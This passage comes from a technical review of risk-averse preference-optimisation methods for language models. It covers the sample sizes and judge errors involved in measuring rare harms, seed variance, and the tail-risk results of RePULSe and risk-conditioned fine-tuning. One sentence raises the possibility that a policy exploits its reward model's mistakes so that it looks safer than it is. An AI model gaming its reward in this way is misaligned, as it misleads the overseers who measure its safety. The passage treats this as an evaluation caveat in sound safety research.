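|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 | 2,300 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 23,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 235,000 |

Most tests of DPO variants use between tens and a few thousand prompts, which is enough for the first row and sometimes the second. Alami and colleagues' adversarial test is large enough for the third.

Sampling many answers to a few prompts is a poor substitute for using more prompts. If a model answers each of 83 prompts 36 times, it produces 2,988 responses, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 2,988 responses provide about as much information on the overall failure rate as 160 independent ones. Repeated sampling is still useful for finding prompts on which a model usually behaves well but occasionally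 does not.

The judge's errors also matter more as harm becomes rarer. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful response but also flags 1 safe response in 1,000. About 10 out of every 11 flagged responses would then be false alarms, and halving the true rate of harm would lower the measured rate by less than 5 per cent. At such rates, people have to read the flagged responses and some of the unflagged ones, since a classifier that misses a type of harm will miss it in both models' responses.

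These sample sizes don't account for differences between training runs. A million responses from one DPO model and one SafeDPO model would measure those two models' failure rates precisely, but the gap between them could still come from the random order of the training data. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the random seed requires several runs of each method. Of the methods in the table, only Ra-DPO, SafeDPO and group-robust training are known to have been trained more than once, and the SafeDPO experiments did not repeat standard DPO.

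### Methods that sample during training

Some risk-averse methods generate new responses during training, as RLHF does. Their developers have reported tail statistics more often but have compared the methods with other forms of reinforcement learning, not with DPO.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced risk-conditioned fine-tuning, report CVaR over five seeds. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and measured harm with a learned cost model. Among their baselines were models trained for one fixed level of $\alpha$ by the earlier method of risk-averse RLHF. These are the results on a harmlessness task, with higher scores meaning less harm:

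| Model | CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | CVaR, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained for $\alpha=0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The model trained for $\alpha=0.1$ was much better in the worst fifth of outcomes than the one trained for $\alpha=0.9$. The gap is large compared with the spread of about 0.2 between seeds. More caution also improved the score at $\alpha=0.8$, where one might expect it to lower the score. This fits the earlier finding that the method's objective has the same exact optimum at every $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ mainly affects how training reaches that optimum.

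On film reviews, the more cautious model scored higher in the worst fifth but lower at $\alpha=0.8$. The model trained for $\alpha=0.1$ scored 0.66 and 0.79 respectively, while the one trained for $\alpha=0.9$ scored 0.29 and 0.89. The harmlessness task rewarded only low harm, so it does not show whether caution also reduced helpfulness. The worst fifth is also broad enough that a harm occurring once in 1,000 responses would barely affect its score.

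Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, went after rarer outputs. (They are not the teams behind DOOR and B-DPO.) As ordinary reinforcement learning makes bad responses rarer, it also samples them less often and so has fewer chances to suppress them. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the bad responses that the main model might still produce, then lowers their probability. The second model aims to sample from

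$$\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa r(x,y)} .$$

This has a close link to entropic risk, whose gradient is $-\frac1\kappa\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. If the second model sampled perfectly and RePULSe gave the bad responses a weight $w$, each update would follow the gradient of

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[r]+w\kappa\,\mathrm{Ent}_\kappa(r),$$

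apart from the KL penalty. RePULSe is therefore an approximate way of optimising a static risk measure over outputs. It can do so because it has a reward model and fresh samples, both of which offline DPO lacks.

In a small test, a model had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe kept lowering it, with almost no difference in average reward.

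Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using 10 and 5 seeds respectively. They sampled 50,000 test responses from each smaller model and 10,000 from each larger one. They measured the share of responses whose reward fell below a threshold chosen to capture egregiously bad text, and plotted it against average reward minus the KL penalty. At low failure rates, RePULSe had a better trade-off than the baselines, and plots of CVaR led to similar conclusions.

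This design, with many responses, several seeds and a curve instead of a single point, is close to what a test of risk-averse DPO needs. But the experiment used the same reward model to train the policy and to identify its failures, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would look safer than it was. RePULSe's advantage also depended on training nearly to convergence. With a weaker KL penalty, baselines that had twice as many updates to the main model did far better than RePULSe.

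Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO may not generalise to bad outputs that are missing or rare in its dataset, but they did not train a DPO model to test this. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares its method, RAD, with Safe RLHF instead of DPO. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm costs instead of the average, and users can choose which quantiles count most. It had fewer safety violations than Safe RLHF and similar helpfulness. The tests for RePULSe and risk-conditioned fine-tuning score finished text, so researchers could run them on DPO models without changing either method.
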